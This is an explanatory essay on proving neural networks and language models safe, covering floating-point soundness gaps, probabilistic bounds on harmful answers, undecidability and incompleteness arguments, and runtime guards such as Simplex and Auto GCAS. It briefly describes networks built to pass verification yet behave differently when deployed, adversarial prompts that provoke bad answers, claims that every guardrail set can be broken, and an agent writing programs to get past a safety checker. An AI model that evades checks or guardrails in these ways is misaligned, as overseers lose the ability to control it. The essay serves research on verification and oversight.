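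### Does the proof cover the network that runs?

All these methods treat a network as a mathematical function of exact real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each step. As a result, the order of an addition can change its answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

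2^53 + 1 − 2^53

The exact value of 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 is 1. In the common double-precision format, a computer can't store 2^53 + 1, so it may round that sum down to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1.

A network adds up thousands of numbers in this way, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds are correct for the ideal network, from practical soundness, where they are correct for the deployed one. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first correctly computes the ideal result as exactly 1. If the deployed program adds first, it returns 0, which is outside the proved bounds. Giving the verifier more digits wouldn't help, because its result for the ideal network was already correct.

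Such failures occur in networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified as robust around certain images. They ran the classifiers with five standard implementations of the same calculation and, for each implementation, found permitted changes to the images that altered the answer. Researchers have also built networks that pass verification and then behave differently when deployed.

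How much this matters depends largely on where the network came from. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for errors in the certificates of an exact-arithmetic certifier on three ordinary image classifiers. It found false certificates for all three, but only for changes of about two millionths or less, measured as the overall distance between two images. It found none at the sizes people normally care about, between 0.141 and 0.3. Rounding errors in these networks were tiny, and most certificates had plenty of margin.

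The same is probably true of the braking car if its maker trained the network honestly. Rounding might shift a distance estimate by a small fraction of a centimetre, which hardly matters when the error bound is 3 metres. But a maker who buys or downloads a network can't assume this, because a verifier that ignores rounding can't distinguish a network with harmless rounding errors from one with dangerous ones. I therefore think rounding is mainly a security problem, and a minor one for developers who control their own training.

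### Closing the gap

One remedy is to use fixed-point arithmetic in the deployed network. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so a computer can add them like whole numbers, and the order of addition makes no difference as long as the total doesn't grow too large for the format. Szász and colleagues note that this makes practically sound verification possible, and Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. The developer must first convert the network, which may change its answers slightly, and then verify the converted version.

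Another remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier starts from a quick test of robustness. It calculates the network's margin, meaning the lead of the winning class over each of the others, and a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If

margin > L × ε

then no change of size ε can overturn the answer. The test takes milliseconds, but it applies to the ideal network. Murray calculates separately how far rounding could move the outputs, for every input within the permitted distance, and requires the margin to cover that as well.

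His certifier rejected every certificate that his earlier search had shown to be false. Accounting for rounding lost few certificates on most of the networks. It lost more on the CIFAR-10 network, although measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method covers only fairly simple networks and assumes that the hardware follows the standard rules for rounding. It also allows for the worst case at every step, so it may reject valid certificates.

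Verifiers can also be wrong because they are programs and can have bugs. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and so could not guarantee soundness. A formally verified certifier addresses this with a proof about its own code. The exact-arithmetic certifier by Tobler and others, which Murray examined, has such a proof. It issued false certificates because the proof did not cover networks running in floating point, not because of bugs. The weakness of Murray's own certifier is in its code. He checked his mathematics with Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a proof, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a proof about its code. He developed both with the help of generative AI. This matters little for the mathematics, because Rocq checks it, but the Python program has been checked only by testing and review.

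VNN-COMP results show how common mistakes are among verification tools. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new entry, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. They recorded none for Vibecheck or PyRAT.

These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a real counterexample. If no tool does, the false proof earns 10 points.

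Problems with known answers can expose such proofs. One set in the contest, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from 100 logic puzzles, using much the same construction as Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness. Half the puzzles have a solution, and the right answer for each network is known in advance. Another set, SoundnessBench, includes networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks tend to miss. A verifier that reports a proof of the property for one of these networks must be faulty. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to score future contests.

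The organisers have already changed the rules on rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to stay exactly within the limits. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers could not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

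In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce a written proof with each positive answer. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so users would have to trust the checker but not the verifier. They would also have to trust the specification and assume that the network's arithmetic matches the proof.

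## What can and cannot be proved about a language model?

A language model is also a neural network, so in principle the same methods apply to it. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Almost every part of this process makes verification difficult.

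A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. There are vastly more possible camera images, but a verifier can cover many of them at once by allowing every pixel a small range of values and bounding the output for the whole range in one calculation. Tokens have no such ranges, since nothing lies halfway between "nurse" and "curse". Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. A verifier that has to check each text separately faces about 10^73 cases if ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt may change.

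There are 10^160 possible 32-token answers to a single prompt, and the model normally gives each of them a probability above zero. A claim that a model *cannot* produce a certain sentence is therefore almost never true. A realistic claim is "the probability of a bad answer to this prompt is at most p".

A proof that a model avoids bad answers needs a definition of "bad", and harmfulness has no accepted formal definition. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a tool that looks for insecure code. A proof then covers only the oracle's verdict.

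Finally, language models are very large. One set of problems in the VNN-COMP contest uses vision transformers with at most 76,000 weights, while a language model with 70 billion weights has almost a million times as many. Bounds that loosen a little at each layer tend to become useless in a network of that size.

### Proofs about a filter

One response is to verify a much smaller classifier that screens the language model's input. Ladner and colleagues describe safeNLP, a set of contest problems that uses two such classifiers. One screens for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this when asked. The other screens for medical questions, where bad advice could hurt someone.

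Each classifier has 128 hidden units and sorts sentences into two classes. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers, which is the classifier's only input. For each sentence in the class of interest, the benchmark has variants with the same meaning, made by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all these variants. The benchmark has 1,080 such checks, each with a 20-second limit.

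The box gives the verifier the numeric neighbourhood that text lacks, so bound propagation works again. But a phrasing the creators didn't think of may fall outside the box, and the proof takes Sentence-BERT's embeddings as given. Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems, but a proof about the filter does not cover what the language model does with prompts the filter lets through.

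### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

BEAVER checks the language model itself, one prompt at a time, against a requirement such as that an answer contain no private email address. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token. It then repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text and runs the model again to get the probabilities of the next token. Whenever an answer is complete, an oracle accepts or rejects it based on the requirement.

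Suppose that at some point the accepted answers have a total probability of 0.65, the rejected ones 0.15, and the unfinished texts 0.20. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.65 and 0.85 (0.65 + 0.20), however the unfinished texts end. Such bounds are certain at every stage, and more computing can only narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring the texts resolves every text above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

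They call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches 0.9 and risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, as in this example. Otherwise it stays open. They tested five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion weights. Each of the 300 prompts per task combined a request from a safety benchmark with instructions designed to provoke a bad answer. The table gives results for two of the three tasks.

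| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open | Toxic language: risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Of these 3,000 cases, the verifier proved 1,561 risky and 432 safe, and could not decide the other 1,007. The prompts were adversarial, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. But the results show that proofs are possible for a model with 70 billion weights, in about two minutes per prompt. A sampling method with the same budget, which drew complete answers at random and added up their probabilities, proved far fewer prompts risky, especially for toxic language.

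The certificates have other weaknesses. A "safe" prompt may still produce a bad answer one time in ten. For toxic language, the oracle was a classifier with a cut-off score of 0.5, so the proof covers only how that classifier labels answers. Answers could have at most 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, and the number of texts to explore grows rapidly with length. The bounds also apply to only one setting of the randomness in the model's answers. Calculating them requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

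Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On the coding task, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, they proved that the final answer would fail the check more than one time in ten, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

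A lower bound on the probability of a *harmful* answer is easier to calculate, because the verifier can add up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds and ignore the rest. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports such bounds for several open-weight models. The bound was often above zero even for prompts where ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. It was usually below one in a million, but the true probability could be much higher, so a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt but not that it is safe.

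Users write many different prompts, so a certificate for a single prompt has limited value. *Lumos* (2025) describes certification over a distribution of prompts, in which the tester draws prompts at random, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a range that probably contains the true rate. Wadhwa and colleagues combine this method with their own bounds for each prompt. With 95% confidence, each of their five models had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address for at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test. The bounds for each sampled prompt are certain, but extending them to the whole distribution is a statistical inference, and the results apply to real use only if real prompts resemble that distribution.

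### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

These methods explore a model's answers without using any knowledge of how it produces them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower limits on the accuracy of tiny transformers they had trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

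For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one could run a network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) lists. But the networks had learned to give the most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. One can therefore prove separately that larger numbers receive more weight and that the copying works, then combine the results. This takes far fewer calculations than trying every list.

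Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, and proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was the small irregularities in the weights that no account explained. A proof has to assume the worst about all of them at once, so their possible effects add up. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later used the same approach on small networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. In both cases, every input had one correct answer, unlike most requests to a chatbot.

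### Assurance about frontier models

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities for AI safety research identified by more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. It describes quantitative and formal verification as a potentially strong foundation for safe systems, but concludes that the models and methods of the time did not allow strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable ones, would behave.

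The 2025 judgement still holds, although later work has changed the picture in part. BEAVER now calculates certain bounds on a large language model's answers that many researchers considered infeasible. But strong assurance about a frontier system would require very low probabilities of failure over long answers and sequences of actions, for prompts that nobody chose in advance. The new certificates cover 32 tokens, use a threshold of 90%, and left a third of the cases in the table open.

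### Does Rice's theorem rule it out?

Some writers argue that the problem is more fundamental than the amount of computation a proof requires. They often cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

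The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Now suppose someone had an algorithm that could always tell whether a program would ever delete a certain file. For any M and w, one could write a new program Q that does the following:

1. Run M on w, with no outside effects.
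2. If M stops, delete the file.

Q deletes the file exactly when M stops on w, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument works for any other property of behaviour. If a program that runs forever without doing anything visible has the property, step 2 of Q should imitate some program that lacks it. Otherwise, step 2 should imitate a program that has it. Determining whether Q has the property would then reveal whether M stops on w.

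In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether they may run. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is true. In general, running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it performs, but cannot show that it will never perform one.

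Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network with bounded input. Such a network performs a set number of calculations for each token and then stops. If the prompt and the answer also have maximum lengths, there are finitely many cases, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. Checking 10^5,000 prompts would take far too long in practice, but the problem is still decidable. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for *every* program, so someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

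The theorem becomes relevant when a model acts as an agent that can store files, read them back and run code. With unlimited memory and time, such a system can carry out any computation, so deciding whether it will ever delete a particular file is in general as hard as the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if the agent's memory is limited, as it is on any real computer, or if an operator stops the agent after a fixed number of steps.

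However, Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit does not make the question easy. He describes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that finishes well before the time limit is wrong about this program. Therefore, for some programs, a checker that is never wrong must take about as long as running the program to the time limit in an isolated environment.

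Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. Running each program for 64 steps missed only two of the unsafe ones, and running each for 128 steps missed none. He cautions that these programs don't represent the ones AI agents write. An attacker, or an agent trying to get past the checker, could write the difficult kind.

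### The incompleteness arguments

Two other arguments draw on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that the theorem limits the verification of AI no matter how much computing power is available.

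The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will do. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it should follow as a single string x. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of all strings represent compliant behaviour, so some compliant strings must be complex. He also assumes that the verifier is a sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list one after another. His theorem is that, once n is large enough, this verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

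x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

Suppose it could. A short program could then search the proofs for one of these statements and print the x in it. The program would need a fixed number of bits, plus roughly log n bits to record n. x would then have a description far shorter than n bits, so K(x) could not be greater than n.

Hasan's theorem rules out proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, but a safety verifier only needs to prove compliance. The difficulty comes entirely from the complexity, since Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove high complexity for any string, compliant or not. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity therefore does not follow from the theorem.

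For the braking car, x might contain a distance estimate, the controller's decision and a million random pixels. The pixels make x complex, but a verifier needs only one comparison to check that the car brakes when the estimate is 30 metres or less. Whenever a program can calculate whether a case complies, a verifier can run it to certify every compliant case. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, but if his conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no valid proof.

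The other argument, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, concerns guardrails, the filters and training meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) set out to extend Gödel's theorem to attacks on such systems. He has since published a proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. The argument treats guardrails as a fixed set of rules, like the axioms of a mathematical theory, and relies on the limitless ways of expressing an intention in human language. It does not show how to find the prompts.

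The claim has exceptions if taken literally. A system that refuses every request has one guardrail, and no prompt can defeat it. If prompts have a maximum length, a finite but impractically long list could also block every harmful one. The claim therefore makes sense only for guardrails that let useful requests through and are small compared with the number of possible prompts.

Incompleteness also doesn't determine which kind of mistake a guardrail makes. A guardrail that refused everything it couldn't prove harmless would block harmless requests instead of admitting harmful ones. A general chatbot with such a guardrail would refuse almost everything, so Vassilev is probably right that in practice useful guardrails will always have gaps. However, the lack of a formal definition of harm may explain those gaps better than Gödel's theorem does.

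Vassilev recommends searching continuously for new attacks, updating the guardrails after each discovery, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. On this view, evidence that a chatbot resists attack needs constant renewal.

### Designing systems that can be proved safe

None of these theorems prevents an engineer from building a provably safe system. The undecidability results concern a checker that must judge every possible program. An engineer can instead choose a design for which a proof exists, and a gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without one.

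Pérez-Acle states this exactly. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the safe programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A that it can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing unsafe. It doesn't have to contain every safe program, so such a set may exist even when no algorithm can decide whether a program is in P. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe.

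This approach rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on every machine of a very simple type, using the crude rule that no forbidden instruction may appear anywhere. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A cleverer rule would admit more. He also advises people who write requirements to ask for something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because a finite observation can confirm that a program did something but not that it never will.

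*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment should follow from a system's architecture, and that developers should build machines that are certain to halt instead of trying to check arbitrary models afterwards.

How much this helps with language models depends on whether any provable design is also useful. Programmers write eBPF programs to pass the verifier, but a language model's weights come from training, and no known training method produces both a capable general model and a proof that it behaves well. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to change that.

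Developers can restrict what a model is able to do. Suppose a bank lets its chatbot choose only from 200 approved answers. A short program can enforce this, and proving that customers never see any other text requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The proof does not rule out the model giving a customer the wrong approved answer.

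## How does runtime assurance limit a component that cannot be proved safe?

The bank in the last example doesn't have to trust its chatbot, because a short program filters the model's answers before they reach the customer. Engineers protect cars, aircraft and robots in a similar way, called runtime assurance. A monitor watches an untrusted component while the system runs, and a trusted backup takes over before the system becomes unsafe. This is harder than filtering text, because the monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. A filter can withhold a bad answer at the last moment, but a car needs room to stop.

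### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has four parts:

- The untrusted controller does the job well most of the time. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person.
- The backup controller does much less, but is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor predicts whether the system would stay safe if it obeyed the untrusted controller's next command.
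- The switch sends either that command or the backup's command to the machine.

The monitor, switch and backup make up a guard. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast new sorting program may have bugs, but a short program can check whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, or the new program takes too long, an older, slower, verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whether or not the new program works. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

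The backup can be less capable than the untrusted controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose AI models, calls this asymmetry fundamental. A self-driving car's backup, for example, might only be able to stop the car.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the safety proof covers only the guard, so it doesn't get harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after each controller update. They add that developers still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

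### When the guard must act

Suppose the maker of the braking car adds a second neural network that decides when to speed up and when to brake. The maker limits the car to 20 metres per second and adds a guard that checks the car's state ten times a second and can only apply full braking. As before, the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at present, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the obstacle. A car 2 metres from the obstacle at full speed is in this set, but it will certainly crash. The recoverable set, which they call the safe set, is smaller. It contains only states from which the backup can keep the system within the constraint set for ever. If d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, the braking car is in the recoverable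 set when

d ≥ v² / 16

because it needs v² / (2 × 8) metres to stop.

The guard works as follows:

1. Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates what state the car would be in at the next check.
2. If that state is recoverable, the switch lets the command through.
3. If it isn't, the switch applies the brakes. The car's present state is recoverable, so braking now prevents a crash.

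In both cases the car is still in the recoverable set at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. A car that starts in the recoverable set therefore never leaves it, whatever commands the driving network chooses.

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres between checks and then needs 25 metres to stop, so the guard must act at 27 metres. Without the speed limit, the network could accelerate the car at, say, 3 metres per second every second until the next check, and the guard would have to act at about 27.8 metres.

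The proof also depends on the car starting in a recoverable state and on the guard having the right model of the road. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is no longer in a recoverable state, and braking can't prevent a collision. On the wet road described earlier, where the car needs 40 metres to stop, the guard must act at 42 metres. Engineers can design for the weakest braking they expect, but the guard will then intervene much earlier than necessary on dry roads.

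A better backup enlarges the recoverable set. The largest recoverable set that any control could achieve is called the "viability kernel". A car 20 metres from the obstacle can't stop in time but may be able to swerve, so it could be in the viability kernel but outside the recoverable set of a guard that only brakes.

One formula describes the recoverable set for the braking car, but calculating the whole set in advance may be infeasible for an aircraft with many changing quantities. The monitor can instead simulate what the backup would do from the predicted state. That state is recoverable if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can stay indefinitely. A car can stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can follow a safe orbit. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but its predictions become less accurate the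 further ahead they reach. The guard in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* therefore calculates a set of states that the car could reach, and switches to the backup if that set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

With simulation, a system can also use a backup that nobody has verified. The backup proposes a complete escape plan at each step, and the monitor checks it. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, it prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

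A guard also needs a rule for returning control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after its mistakes. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested this on a model of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The backup took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, and retraining helped the neural network avoid later violations.

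### How much sensing error a proof can tolerate

The 27-metre threshold holds only if the guard receives the true distance. If the guard relies on the camera network instead, the threshold rises to 30 metres, as in the original braking proof, because the car's perception contract bounds the network's error at 3 metres.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois introduced perception contracts. The group starts by assuming that a vehicle would be safe if it perceived the world perfectly. The researchers then calculate how much perception error its control system can tolerate, and estimate statistically whether the neural network's error stays within that bound. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping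 the reading 5 below the limit.

For the braking car, a guard that brakes when the network estimates the obstacle is T metres away can tolerate an overestimate of up to T − 27 metres. If the guard brakes at 35 metres, the network can overestimate the distance by up to 8 metres, but the car will usually stop further from the obstacle than it needs to.

The contract can also be less strict than "always within 3 metres". To prevent a crash, the estimate only has to be 30 metres or less whenever the true distance is 27 metres or less. An estimate that is too short may cause needless braking, but the car won't hit the obstacle.

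Nautilus reports that Mitra's group has proved the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for autonomous aircraft. In February 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had found in simulations that the method improved an aircraft's alignment with the runway, and planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year. The evidence about perception is statistical, so fog or glare beyond anything in the test data could still break the contract.

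### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it completely. A car that only ever intervenes with full braking is unpleasant to ride in, and rapid switching between controllers can wear out machinery. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. For the braking car,

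h = d − v² / 16

The guard permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, the car may approach the edge of the recoverable set quickly. As h shrinks, the car must approach more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general form in which a suitable increasing function of h replaces αh.

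If u is the acceleration that the driving network requests, the inequality for the car becomes

u ≤ 8 × (αh / v − 1)

The guard then applies the permitted acceleration closest to the request. The table shows the guard's response when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, α is 1 and the network requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second. For simplicity, it leaves out the camera's error and the delay between checks.

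| Distance (metres) | h (metres) | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

At 65 metres the guard does not change the network's command. At 45 metres it stops the car from speeding up, and at 35 metres it brakes at half strength, unless the network's command already brakes harder than that. Full braking satisfies the inequality throughout the recoverable set, so the guard always has a permitted command to apply there.

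A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α at 4, the guard would permit acceleration at 35 metres. Finding a suitable h for a complex machine is usually the hardest part of the method. Engineers can allow for disturbances such as wind by requiring the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, which makes the guard more cautious.

The Robotarium is a robotics laboratory where remote users upload their own programs to control the robots. A filter changes the robots' commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions, so the operators don't have to check each program in advance.

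### Shields for learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. A designer can subtract reward for dangerous actions, but this does not guarantee that the program will avoid them, and a badly chosen penalty can harm performance. A shield instead blocks dangerous actions and can do so during training as well as afterwards, which matters when the learner is a physical robot.

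If the system has finitely many states, software can calculate the recoverable set by elimination. It first removes the forbidden states, then repeatedly removes any state where every available action could lead to a removed state, until no more states qualify. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining states.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Each step moves it one square and uses one unit of charge, and it must never run out of charge anywhere except at the charger. The elimination leaves exactly the states where the robot has at least as many units of charge as squares to the charger. If the robot is five squares away with six units left, the shield stops it from moving further out, because it would then be six squares away with five units. The shield allows any move that keeps the robot within the remaining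 states.

This calculation needs a correct model of what each action can do, and the number of states grows very quickly in realistic problems. Hobbs and colleagues also say that how best to include a guard in training is still an open question.

### A guard for fighter pilots

The most thoroughly tested guard described here, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control from a human pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

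The system uses a form of the Simplex design. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it performed one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and carries out the manoeuvre when the path would hit the ground or enter a safety margin above it.

Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure during testing, which ended in autumn 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research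 Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but testing the 98% figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation sensor, for example, might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

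The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft can still avoid the ground. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

This record is good evidence for the design of the guard, but it applies less directly to AI in traffic. Auto GCAS doesn't need a neural network to find the ground, because the terrain is fixed and the aircraft carries a map of it.

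Guards can also conflict. An aircraft might need to climb to avoid the ground when another aircraft is above it. The US Air Force's combined system chooses a manoeuvre that avoids both. Separate guards are easier to verify, but a program must then choose between them. One such design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

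### Judging a guard

A guard can fail by missing a danger or by acting when there is none. Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. The right balance depends on the task. A lift door should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. But one pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

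Suppose the braking car's guard prevents one crash every 100,000 kilometres and brakes needlessly once every 10,000. The driver gets ten false alarms for each real emergency, and may well switch the guard off before it is needed. Needless braking can therefore lead to deaths even if it hurts nobody directly.

Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring how long the guard is in control, how much it changes commands, how close to danger it acts and how large a recoverable set it leaves. Together, these measures give an idea of how much the guard reduces performance.

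F3269 was ASTM International's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It puts most of the verification burden on the monitor, switch and backup, so an aircraft can use a controller that could not pass current certification by itself. It also covers designs with several backups, such as one for avoiding other aircraft and one for avoiding the ground. The original version followed Simplex, and a later version allows other kinds of filter.

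A guard isn't always worthwhile, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and targets for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Should developers guard AI instead of trusting it?

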